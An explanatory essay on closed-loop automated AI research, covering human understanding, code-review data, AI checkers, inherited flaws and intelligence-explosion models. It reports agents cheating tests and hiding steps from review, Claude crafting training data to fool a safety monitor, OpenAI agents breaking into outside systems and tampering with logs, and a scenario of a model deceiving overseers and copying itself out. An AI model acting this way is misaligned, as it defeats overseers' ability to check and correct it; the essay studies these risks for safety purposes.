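A supervisor needs all three, since strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. The standard is otherwise fairly modest. A software engineer must be able to reason about what the program assumes, what must always remain true while it runs, and how it can fail, but doesn't have to remember programming syntax or be able to write the program by hand. Lin and colleagues want institutions to test this without AI assistance, for example by planting a bug and asking the engineer to diagnose it. They say an engineer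 below the threshold would hand the problem back to the AI system when something broke.

*Position* also claims that oversight collapses abruptly once understanding falls below some level. This is more doubtful, because the paper contains no experiment and no measured threshold. In the mechanism it describes, AI assistance makes up for missing understanding as long as everything is normal, and the first serious anomaly exposes the gap. That would explain why people discover the loss of oversight suddenly, but the loss could have been gradual. A gradual decline would offer no natural place to set a minimum standard.

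### Whether understanding is already declining

The best experimental evidence comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study that ran against the company's commercial interest. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers, most with at least seven years of experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o chat assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

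The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 0.74 standard deviations. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points, but 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code most needs. One likely reason is that programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors and had to fix them, while those with AI ran into one.

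How participants used the assistant seems to have greatly affected their quiz scores. Four had it write all the code and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. Seven asked only about concepts, fixed their own errors and averaged 65%. The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so the better learners may just have asked better questions. Still, people can evidently use AI and understand the result.

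The experiment lasted about an hour and tested whether people learn something new, not whether they lose what they already know. Learning may matter more for AI research, because its methods change so often. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with agents, which demand less of the user than a chat assistant does, but they did not test this. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants in the comparison group, who were supposed to work without AI, used it anyway.

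Two larger studies support the view that AI's effect on people's skills depends on how they use it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and compared their records with entry to supervised contests that prohibit AI. The patterns are consistent with these contests admitting people who use AI to practise and excluding those who use it instead of practising, even though both groups may produce the same work with AI. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described taking on work that had been beyond them. Some had learned new skills from AI, and some had written down their unspoken standards so that AI could follow them. These are self-reports, and people can easily overestimate what they have learned, but they suggest that judgement can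 grow alongside the use of AI.

None of these studies looked at AI research. Bodkin and colleagues came closer by examining how people review code in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in general use, with October 2025 to June 2026. When someone proposes a change to shared code, another person usually reads it and may comment on particular lines. The study used these comments as a rough measure of attention.

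People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in 2024, but they wrote far fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024, they wrote about four comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for changes with no sign of AI use and to 36% for changes with traceable AI use.

Meanwhile, the median amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose about 3.0-fold among those with detected AI use and 2.3-fold among the rest. Multiplying each increase by the matching comment rate gives about 1.1 in both cases (3.0 × 0.36 and 2.3 × 0.46). This calculation is rough because the two sets of figures cover somewhat different groups, but it suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments per contributor as before, spread over two to three times as much code. If so,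 reviewers have not become careless, and urging them to be more careful would achieve little.

Fewer comments per line could also have innocent causes. AI-written code may contain fewer of the small slips that reviewers used to point out, and the line counts include automatically generated files. Bodkin and colleagues counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on any one change, which lowers the rate for very large changes. Their method also misses much AI use because some tools leave no trace, so the "no sign of AI" group certainly contains AI-written code.

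Their other comparisons are less secure. Changes with traceable AI use were less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the averages give more weight to projects with more contributors. The lowest review rates, below 30%, were for 42 "fleet" accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone and did not establish how much AI they used. Open-source projects may also work quite differently from the private laboratories that build frontier models.

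Accounts from inside those laboratories are mostly personal remarks, several of which Bodkin and colleagues collected. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and that researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models drive. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" wrote that staff had little choice but to ask another copy of Astra, the company's model, to read what the first had produced, though people had still been reading the code a generation or so of models earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* mentions an Anthropic engineer who had not written a line of code in five months.

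Bodkin and colleagues chose these remarks to support a proposal for testing researchers' understanding, and a few candid employees may not be typical. At Anthropic, though, the change is partly deliberate. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a ladder of AI adoption and placed the company on the third step, where people intervene only when something unusual happens. He wrote that the company was "pushing toward" the fourth, where "the loop is fully closed" and Claude starts most of the agents.

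Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a measure of how well its staff understand the work they approve. Both report how often people intervene in an agent's work, but a researcher who tells an agent to try again because a test failed counts as intervening even if they don't know why it failed. The claim that understanding is declining at the leading laboratories is therefore plausible but unproven.

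### Relying on things one does not understand

Even if people's understanding of AI research is declining, they may still be able to control it. Managers approve work they could not do themselves, pilots fly aircraft they could not design, and patients take medicines without knowing any pharmacology. Programmers long ago stopped reading the machine code their tools produce. People have controlled AI research so far even though nobody fully understands neural networks, so control does not require complete understanding.

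*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) proposes that how much understanding is adequate depends on who needs it, what it is about and what it is for. Complete understanding is clearly the wrong standard. For a closed research loop, a more useful comparison is what researchers understood before. Although they could not explain why a trained model gave one answer rather than another, they could usually explain what a change was meant to do, what data they had used, which alternatives had failed and what result would have changed their minds. A closed loop could remove this understanding of the research even if people understood neural networks as well as they did before.

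Bodkin and colleagues set a similar standard. They would expect a research team to understand its design, code and decisions thoroughly and to know its results well, but not to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the rest of the field can. In a fictional example, a team has built software that tests many versions of a model and promotes the best one. The team leader explains the design well and says the software excludes any run that stops early. In fact it fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished run could win, and nobody on the team knows whether that has happened. A person would need to know what the code does to find this fault, but would not need a theory of neural networks.

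The everyday examples also involve more understanding than they seem to. A pilot who cannot design an engine relies on engineers who can, inspectors who test it and investigators who study failures. The understanding is divided among many people who can check one another. Managers are in a similar position as long as someone on their staff understands the work, but in a closed loop there may be nobody who does. A complete archive of AI-written reports would not provide that understanding by itself. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* points out that a store of answers becomes collective understanding only if people can use it.

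Medicines are a harder case, because doctors have prescribed some of them for decades without anyone knowing how they work. A track record can replace understanding here because many patients take the same drug, people other than the manufacturer measure the results, and most harms eventually show up. A self-improving research loop is less constant than a drug. Each round changes the system that does the research, so five good rounds are a record of five somewhat different systems. That record is still evidence about the next round, as a surgeon's record is after a change of technique, but it is weaker evidence if the changes are large or frequent.

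A commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* notes that factories have used neural networks in automatic closed-loop control since the mid-1990s, and that nobody approves each adjustment. Engineers limit how far and how fast the controller may change anything. This is good evidence that people can control a process without following every step, but it requires engineers to know which quantities matter and what values are safe. Researchers could set similar limits for a bounded loop, but it is much less clear what the limits should be for an open-ended one.

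Some industries that can do great harm test the people in charge. Nuclear regulators, for instance, license operators and examine what they know. Bodkin and colleagues concede that these schemes depend on well-understood engineering, which AI lacks. That makes an exam for AI researchers harder to design, but it also strengthens the case for having one.

The remaining possibility is that AI systems, rather than people, check the research. Bodkin and colleagues reject this as a substitute for human understanding until someone proves it adequate. That puts the burden of proof on the laboratories, which seems fair, but it leaves open what would count as proof. One approach they describe, proposed by Chan and colleagues, is for testers to direct an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether the laboratory's usual oversight catches the sabotage. Repeated often enough, this would give the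 director with the switch an independent estimate of how many faults her AI colleague catches. The estimate would cover only the kinds of sabotage the testers had thought to try, and they would need to understand the research fairly well to think of the dangerous ones.

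## Why a closed loop could lead to loss of control

The argument that a closed loop could end people's practical control of AI research has five premises:

1. AI researchers produce far more than people can read.
2. People therefore have to rely on AI systems to check the work, and nobody has shown that these systems are reliable enough.
3. Flaws in one generation of models can pass to the next.
4. Capability is easier to score than alignment, so automation speeds up capability research more.
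5. As people lose expertise and come to depend on the loop, stopping it becomes expensive, and some failures are impossible to undo.

These problems could arise even if no AI system seeks power, although a system that did would make each of them worse. The risk depends heavily on how well AI systems can check AI research, because reliable checkers could read what people cannot and remove flaws before the next generation inherits them.

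### More output than people can read

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much an automated laboratory would write. If 10,000 agents ran nonstop and each produced 1,000 tokens a second, they would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers who did nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, would get through roughly 100 million words a day. If a token counts as a word, they could read about one ten-thousandth of the output. The world's AI computing power has been doubling every seven months, and if the number of agents grew at the same rate, the readable share would fall to about a millionth in four years.

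The figure of 1,000 tokens a second is the least certain. It comes from a chipmaker's demonstration with one model, and real agents spend time waiting for experiments to finish, though Lermen expects other agents to use the chips in the meantime. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or about 17 tokens a second over a full run. At that speed, 10,000 agents would write about 150 times as much as the thousand readers could read, instead of 10,000 times. But Chan and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI's computing power for running models could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, ten times Lermen's total. The conclusion therefore holds even if any one of the numbers is far off.

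People may not need to read everything the agents write. The head of a human laboratory doesn't read every notebook, and most of what agents write is failed attempts and discarded drafts. People could also learn a good deal about what the agents habitually do by examining a random sample of their changes. If 1% of the changes contain a certain fault, someone who examines 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, whether there are 100,000 changes or 10 billion.

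Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults than common ones. If one change in 100,000 is faulty, a sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including a faulty one, and the reader still has to recognise it. Rare faults matter in AI research because a single change to a training method can affect everything the next model does. Even if people read only the changes that the loop adopts and ignored the failed attempts, they could still have far too much to read, because those changes include the training data.

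Companies that investigate their own models already have more material than people can review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The search covered about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other work. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes per transcript, that review would have taken one person more than 380 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had little choice but to use Claude, even though Claude's own conduct was under investigation.

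### AI systems checking AI systems

The large search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search, which relied on AI agents and covered about 141,000 transcripts, had found only three of them. The agents missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and staff found these only in August, while gathering material for METR. They contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. The large search was far more thorough than the earlier one, but nobody has an independent count of incidents to check its result against.

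Lermen argues that relying on AI checkers is circular. People would need a trustworthy AI system to oversee automated research, but learning how to build one is an aim of alignment research. So they may have to rely on the checker before they know whether they can trust it. The checker also has to choose what people see, and if they can read only one page in 10,000, that choice largely determines what they know.

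Automated research could also make the checker's job harder even if the AI systems doing it have nothing to hide. Some experimental methods let a model reason with its internal numbers instead of a written chain of thought that a checker could read. Lermen points out that AI systems doing research might adopt one of these methods for efficiency.

Even so, AI reviewers may turn out to be better than human ones. They can read every line without getting tired, and a company can test them on planted faults as often as it likes. Human review is not a very high standard either, since people now make few comments for the amount of AI-written code they review. As an example of what AI reviewers might add, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts which training examples will make a model misbehave. A language model filtered data more accurately with these predictions than without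 them. The system also identified harmful examples in UltraChat, a collection of chat data that already passes OpenAI's own filter.

A reviewer that does well on a fixed set of data may do worse when the system under review can learn from its verdicts. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this at Anthropic, where screening training data for worrying content is one of several defences. Claude was instructed to write training data that would get past a monitor much like the company's own and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports that Claude succeeded in every run and produced nine such datasets.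 Voss adds that Anthropic reproduced the effect in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model with published parameters.

The researchers designed the test to favour Claude. They told it to cheat the monitor, let it practise, and left out the company's other defences. The result is good evidence that screening alone is not enough, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Claude would cheat the monitor without being told to.

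A closed loop could in principle put similar pressure on a monitor without anyone intending it. If the loop discards data that the monitor rejects and keeps the rest, over many rounds it will favour whatever the monitor accepts. Most of that data could still be harmless. The danger would come from data that passes the monitor, raises the scores the loop optimises and makes the model worse in a way nobody is measuring. The experiment did not test this, because Claude was deliberately looking for harmful data.

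Training data can also do harm even if nobody has disguised it. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models can start giving unsafe or discriminatory answers after training on examples that were appropriate in their original context. Filtering examples one by one may therefore miss the problem, since each may be fine on its own.

Testing the trained model as well as its data helps only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. According to figures from Anthropic that Lermen collected, Claude Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of transcripts from behavioural audits, while probes that read the model's internal activity found signs that it recognised a test in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed this internal signal, misbehaviour rose modestly, so some of the good behaviour seems to have depended on the model recognising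 the test. A checker that read only the transcripts would have missed most of the signs that the probes detected, which is a reason to think that AI checkers with access to a model's internals could do better than people reading transcripts.

### How flaws could pass from one generation to the next

Small flaws might matter in a long series of models because their risks compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a property such as honesty has a 99% chance of surviving each time one generation builds the next, and that nothing restores it once it is lost. The chance that it survives 50 generations is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

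Correction between generations changes the result a great deal. Let p be the chance that the current generation has the property, and c the chance that checkers restore the property in the next generation if the current one lacks it. Then

p(next) = 0.99 × p + c × (1 − p).

After many generations, p settles at c / (c + 0.01). The table compares this kind of repeated correction with a strong check that is made only once.

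| Correction | Chance that generation 50 has the property |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Checkers catch 80% of losses when they happen, and nothing repairs the rest later | 90% |
| Checkers have a 10% chance of restoring a lost property in each generation | 91% |
| Checkers have a 50% chance of restoring it in each generation | 98% |

Even a weak check is useful if it has a fresh chance of finding the flaw in every generation. But the formula assumes that checkers find the flaw as reliably after the property is lost as before. Checkers from the same line of models may share the flaw and fail to recognize it as a flaw. The chance of repair could then drop to zero, which would bring the result back to 61%.

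Nobody has measured the 99% figure, and the result is very sensitive to it. With no correction, a 99.9% chance per generation leaves a 95% chance after 50 generations, while a 95% chance per generation leaves about 8%. A company that trained three new models a year would need almost 17 years to reach 50 generations, so the calculation matters much more if closed loops speed up research.

Experiments on how models lose knowledge support the idea that correction needs an outside reference. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), successive generations of a model learned partly from text that earlier ones had written. When each generation started from the original pretrained parameters, the loss of knowledge levelled off, growing by only 0.007 nats per generation (a nat is a unit of prediction error). When each generation inherited its predecessor's parameters, the loss was still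 growing by 0.07 nats per generation. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) found something similar in a simulation, where a population of models that adopted its own degraded output as its new reference never recovered the items it had lost, whatever real data it received afterwards.

These results are about knowledge and may not hold for honesty or obedience. They still suggest keeping an early model and a body of human-written data outside the loop as a precaution, and going back to them regularly. A laboratory that pretrains every model from scratch already does part of this, but the code, the post-training data and the AIs doing the research still come from the previous generation.

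Training can also shrink or enlarge a flaw, so it is too simple to assume that flaws arise at a constant rate. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested models that had deliberately been given a flaw. The models labelled new data and were then trained on their own labels. Two of the labelling methods reduced reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting a weakness in the grading) in about 80% of runs. But every method made sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) worse more often than better. A loop that trained its models this way might make them more honest about their test results but steadily more agreeable to the people overseeing them.

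It is also uncertain how stable the flaws are. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* builds on earlier findings that training a model on narrow bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found this effect to be quite brittle. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign the models almost immediately, but much of that turned out to depend on the length of the responses in the training data. When response lengths were matched, models switched back and forth between misaligned and aligned as the training data changed. Such unstable flaws may be easier to remove than the inheritance argument assumes, but they could also easily return.

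Flaws can also spread among agents of the same generation, which matters because a closed loop would probably consist of many agents building on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming task with one incorrect test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor code to the tests and allowed them to stop and report the problem. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

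Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The acceptance itself had a large effect, even without a cheat to copy. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated when they had an empty team record and their instructions didn't say this.

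Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 also cheated. A laboratory could therefore have a reviewer that catches almost every cheat and still have a growing number of agents trying to get past it.

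Early warnings from honest agents worked much better. With one cheater in the record and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Cheating spread among agents but persisted less reliably. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had earlier seen a cheat accepted broke the rule again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, most of this difference disappeared, and the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

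The agents' parameters never changed in these experiments, so the cheating spread only through what the agents could read. It could pass to a new generation of models only if the accepted cheats ended up in training data, and Vaid leaves open what would happen then. The tasks were all of one kind, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so the choice of model might prevent much of the problem.

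### Why automation may favour capability

A program can check whether code runs or whether a mathematical answer is correct. It is much harder to check whether a model is honest, or whether it would accept correction when the stakes were high. Lermen argues that AI systems will therefore speed up capability research more than alignment research. A model may be much better at hiding dishonesty than at hiding that it cannot solve a problem. Alignment research also includes questions that no experiment can settle, such as what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

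Agents have also inflated their capability results, as both models did in Owen and Bye's experiment. But a company that adopts a useless training method will probably notice when the next model is no better, whereas it may not notice that a model is less honest until the model has a reason to lie.

Alignment research could speed up considerably and still fall behind capability research if AI can take over even moderately less of the work. Suppose AI makes any research task with a clear score ten times faster and leaves other tasks unchanged. Suppose also that these tasks make up 90% of capability research and 50% of alignment research, percentages invented for illustration. By Amdahl's law, capability research would then become about 5.3 times as fast and alignment research about 1.8 times as fast.

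The main counterevidence is an August experiment by Anthropic, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can already measure. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The experimenters kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method improved the result on the hidden benchmark.

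The agents also cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the experimenters paid 28 human researchers $150 an hour for ideas. On average, the agents passed the best human idea in about six hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 devised post-training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version came close to the released version's alignment scores on the ten failures.

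Some alignment research can therefore be automated. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately left out tasks that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing systems more capable than their overseers and finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. A closed loop would need progress on these tasks, because its safety would depend on AI checkers that people cannot easily check.

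Monitors also found that agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which the experimenters excluded from the results. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score, some built training data that imitated the benchmarks, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated review. The experiment had strict rules, a hidden benchmark and two kinds of monitor, so the rate may be higher in a laboratory with weaker checks. The monitors may also have missed some cases.

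Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In a closed loop, a lot of such training might follow, and a method that makes a model more honest would be much less useful if the next round of capability training wore the effect away.

Part of the imbalance depends on choices that researchers and companies make. Researchers can turn some alignment problems into tasks that can be scored, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues did with attempts to get past a monitor, and companies can give alignment research more computing power. But IFP, an American think tank, warns that companies under pressure from rivals may invest in capability rather than in better monitoring and control. If they do, automation would widen a gap that the companies' own priorities had created.

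### When stopping becomes costly and failures become permanent

Chan and colleagues write that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunities and expertise to find and fix problems. The company would also depend on its AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers without costing more to run than today's systems, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least several million such researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Switching off the AI researchers would then mean giving up nearly all of the company's research, perhaps while its competitors continued theirs.

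The more work people lose by stopping, the more evidence they need before they stop. Suppose a director suspects a fault that would lose her laboratory 1,000 weeks of work. If shutting down to investigate loses 10 weeks, she should do so once the chance of a fault exceeds 1%. If the laboratory depends on the loop so heavily that shutting down loses 100 weeks, she should wait until the chance exceeds 10%. She has the same authority and behaves sensibly in both cases, but in the second she lets through many suspicious changes that she would have investigated in the first.

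People can still decide to stop a closed loop even if stopping is expensive. Airlines have grounded whole fleets after crashes, and a laboratory could reduce the cost by stopping one project at a time, keeping older models ready for use and paying some researchers to stay in practice. But a crash is impossible to miss, while people overseeing a closed loop might have to decide whether to stop it based on reports from the systems they suspect.

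Lermen worries most about a failure that people cannot correct even after they discover it. When something goes wrong with a model today, its developer can return to an earlier version, retrain the model or pause the work. In the scenario Lermen sketches, a misaligned system hides how capable it has become, feeds false data to its overseers and copies itself to rented computers elsewhere, so shutting down the laboratory would no longer be enough to stop it. Some of these steps have precedents; for example, models with published parameters have copied themselves to new servers in controlled tests. Later steps, such as taking over rival companies' data centres and automating the production of robots, need abilities that current models lack.

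The scenario requires many things to go wrong in sequence, so it should not be read as a forecast. But the usual remedies would stop working once a system could keep running somewhere its developer cannot reach. A closed loop might make that point easier to miss if the people in charge had an outdated idea of what their newest model could do.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed AI agents evading control on a smaller scale. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 internal agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents communicated with one another, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than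 70,000 messages.

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' behaviour, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) summarises the main finding as the agents working together over several days to try to make the scoring system accept cheats. On this account, the agents were largely pursuing high scores, which fits the argument's claim that control can fail without any desire for power. They also interfered with the evidence that people would need to check them.

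The incident is weaker evidence that control is impossible to recover. OpenAI and the investigators reconstructed much of what had happened, including the attempts to alter the records, and OpenAI published a technical report. But OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, a long time for agents that work around the clock. Researchers cited by Axios say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

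The OpenAI agents were taking tests that people had set, not designing or training a successor. Vaid's agents and the Claude model that wrote harmful training data were not working in a closed loop either. Each case supports one part of the argument, but nobody has tested whether the parts would combine in a closed loop or whether the loop's own checks would stop them. If the OpenAI agents had instead spent that week preparing training data for the next model, investigators would have had to examine the data and every model trained on it, as well as the agents' messages.

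## Whether a closed loop would speed up

OpenAI says its July incident lasted a week. If AI progress were ten times as fast, the same week would bring ten weeks of today's progress. People would have less time to notice, judge and correct a problem, and a fault could pass into a new model before anyone had finished investigating the old one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that the jumps between released models would grow, so society would get less practice with moderately powerful systems before it met very powerful ones.

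People can lose control of a slow loop too. In the earlier calculation about inherited flaws, the chance that honesty survives depended on the number of generations, so it is 61% for 50 generations whether they take one year or seventeen. Slowness gives people more time to check each generation, but they must also be able to judge what they find. The director who cannot tell faulty reports from sound ones would do no better with a month for each report than with an hour, unless she used the month to learn the subject or hire someone who knew it.

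### The model behind an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues concentrate on a version that needs no extra chips, because AI systems improve only the software: the algorithms, data and code. They adapt a model that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour, human or automated. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. A lower λ means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and E is fixed, the growth rate of A halves every time A doubles.

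Full automation changes this, because better software also supplies more research labour. If a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips whenever A doubles, then E = k × A, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ.

More labour raises the growth rate, and the rising difficulty of ideas lowers it. The ratio of these two effects, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research effort. The table shows what happens if β is 1 and A at first doubles in 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. Nine doublings make A 512 times as large.

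| r | Length of each doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer than the one before | 2 years | 8.9 years |
| 1 | The same as the one before | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter than the one before | 2 weeks | 1.4 years |

If r is below 1, AI systems keep improving, but more and more slowly. If r is exactly 1, growth stays at a constant rate, and above 1 it accelerates.

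Chan and colleagues take their estimate of r from Ho and Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI research and obtained central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, close to the last row of the table. With these values, progress would be ten times as fast as today about 17 months after full automation, assuming that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

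The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% ranges for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured labour crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. That would make r too high for a loop with a fixed supply of chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, and a more capable AI researcher may have ideas that no number of weaker ones would have.

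The average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. Growth in computing power could explain the estimate. If λ were 1 and β fell in proportion, r would be unchanged and progress would still accelerate, but reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17.

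It is also unclear what A should measure. Existing estimates use training efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to this efficiency, but concede that they may be wrong. Ord points out that if A stands for efficiency, the model describes an explosion of labour, in which a company gets many more researchers of the same ability. He considers this a lower limit on what might happen, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

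### Why the time for each round matters

Taken literally, the equation implies that A becomes infinite in a finite time when r is above 1. Ord traces this to the assumption that AI systems improve continuously. They actually improve in rounds, and each round takes what he calls a generation time, which may be seconds for a change to the software around a model and months for a new pretraining run. If rounds can't become shorter than some minimum, only a limited number fit into any period, so A stays finite however much each round adds.

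Growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI replaced people and shortened each round of improvement, then settle into steady exponential growth at machine speed once the rounds could get no shorter. Growth would eventually level off, perhaps because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, so an explosion could end well below the highest possible intelligence.

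The difference between very fast growth and infinite growth hardly matters for human control. A laboratory's staff would probably find research at a steady ten times today's pace just as hard to follow as research that was still speeding up.

### Loops that are only partly closed

The calculation of 17 months starts from full automation. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops that assumption and asks when a research process that may still include people begins to amplify its own improvements. The answer depends on a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

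R = χ × a / σ

The gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The closure, χ (chi), is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after review, testing and training. The hardening, σ (sigma), is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, but if R is below 1, the effect fades.

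Burtsev's closure, χ, does not measure how far people have been removed from the loop. A laboratory whose staff review AI-written changes quickly and well could have a χ close to 1, while a fully autonomous laboratory whose changes mostly fail could have a χ close to 0. Removing people entirely is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a loop to amplify its own progress.

The two models fit together if one measures capability by the logarithm of A. Then a corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R equals r at full closure. With r at 1.39, the average from Ho and Whitfill's figures, R passes 1 once about 72% of the gain reaches the next system. That percentage is only as reliable as the estimate of r, but it means acceleration could begin while people were still doing necessary steps.

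The delay before an improvement returns as better research does not affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast the improvement's effect can grow. Even with unlimited research effort, the growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, where ln is the natural logarithm and τ is the delay. If R is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, the effect takes at least ten months to double.

More money or chips can also speed up progress without changing R, and a loop that has just passed R = 1 may look ordinary at first. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. In one of his simulations, R stayed below 1 throughout, yet feedback from AI shortened the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured the gain or the closure at a real laboratory.

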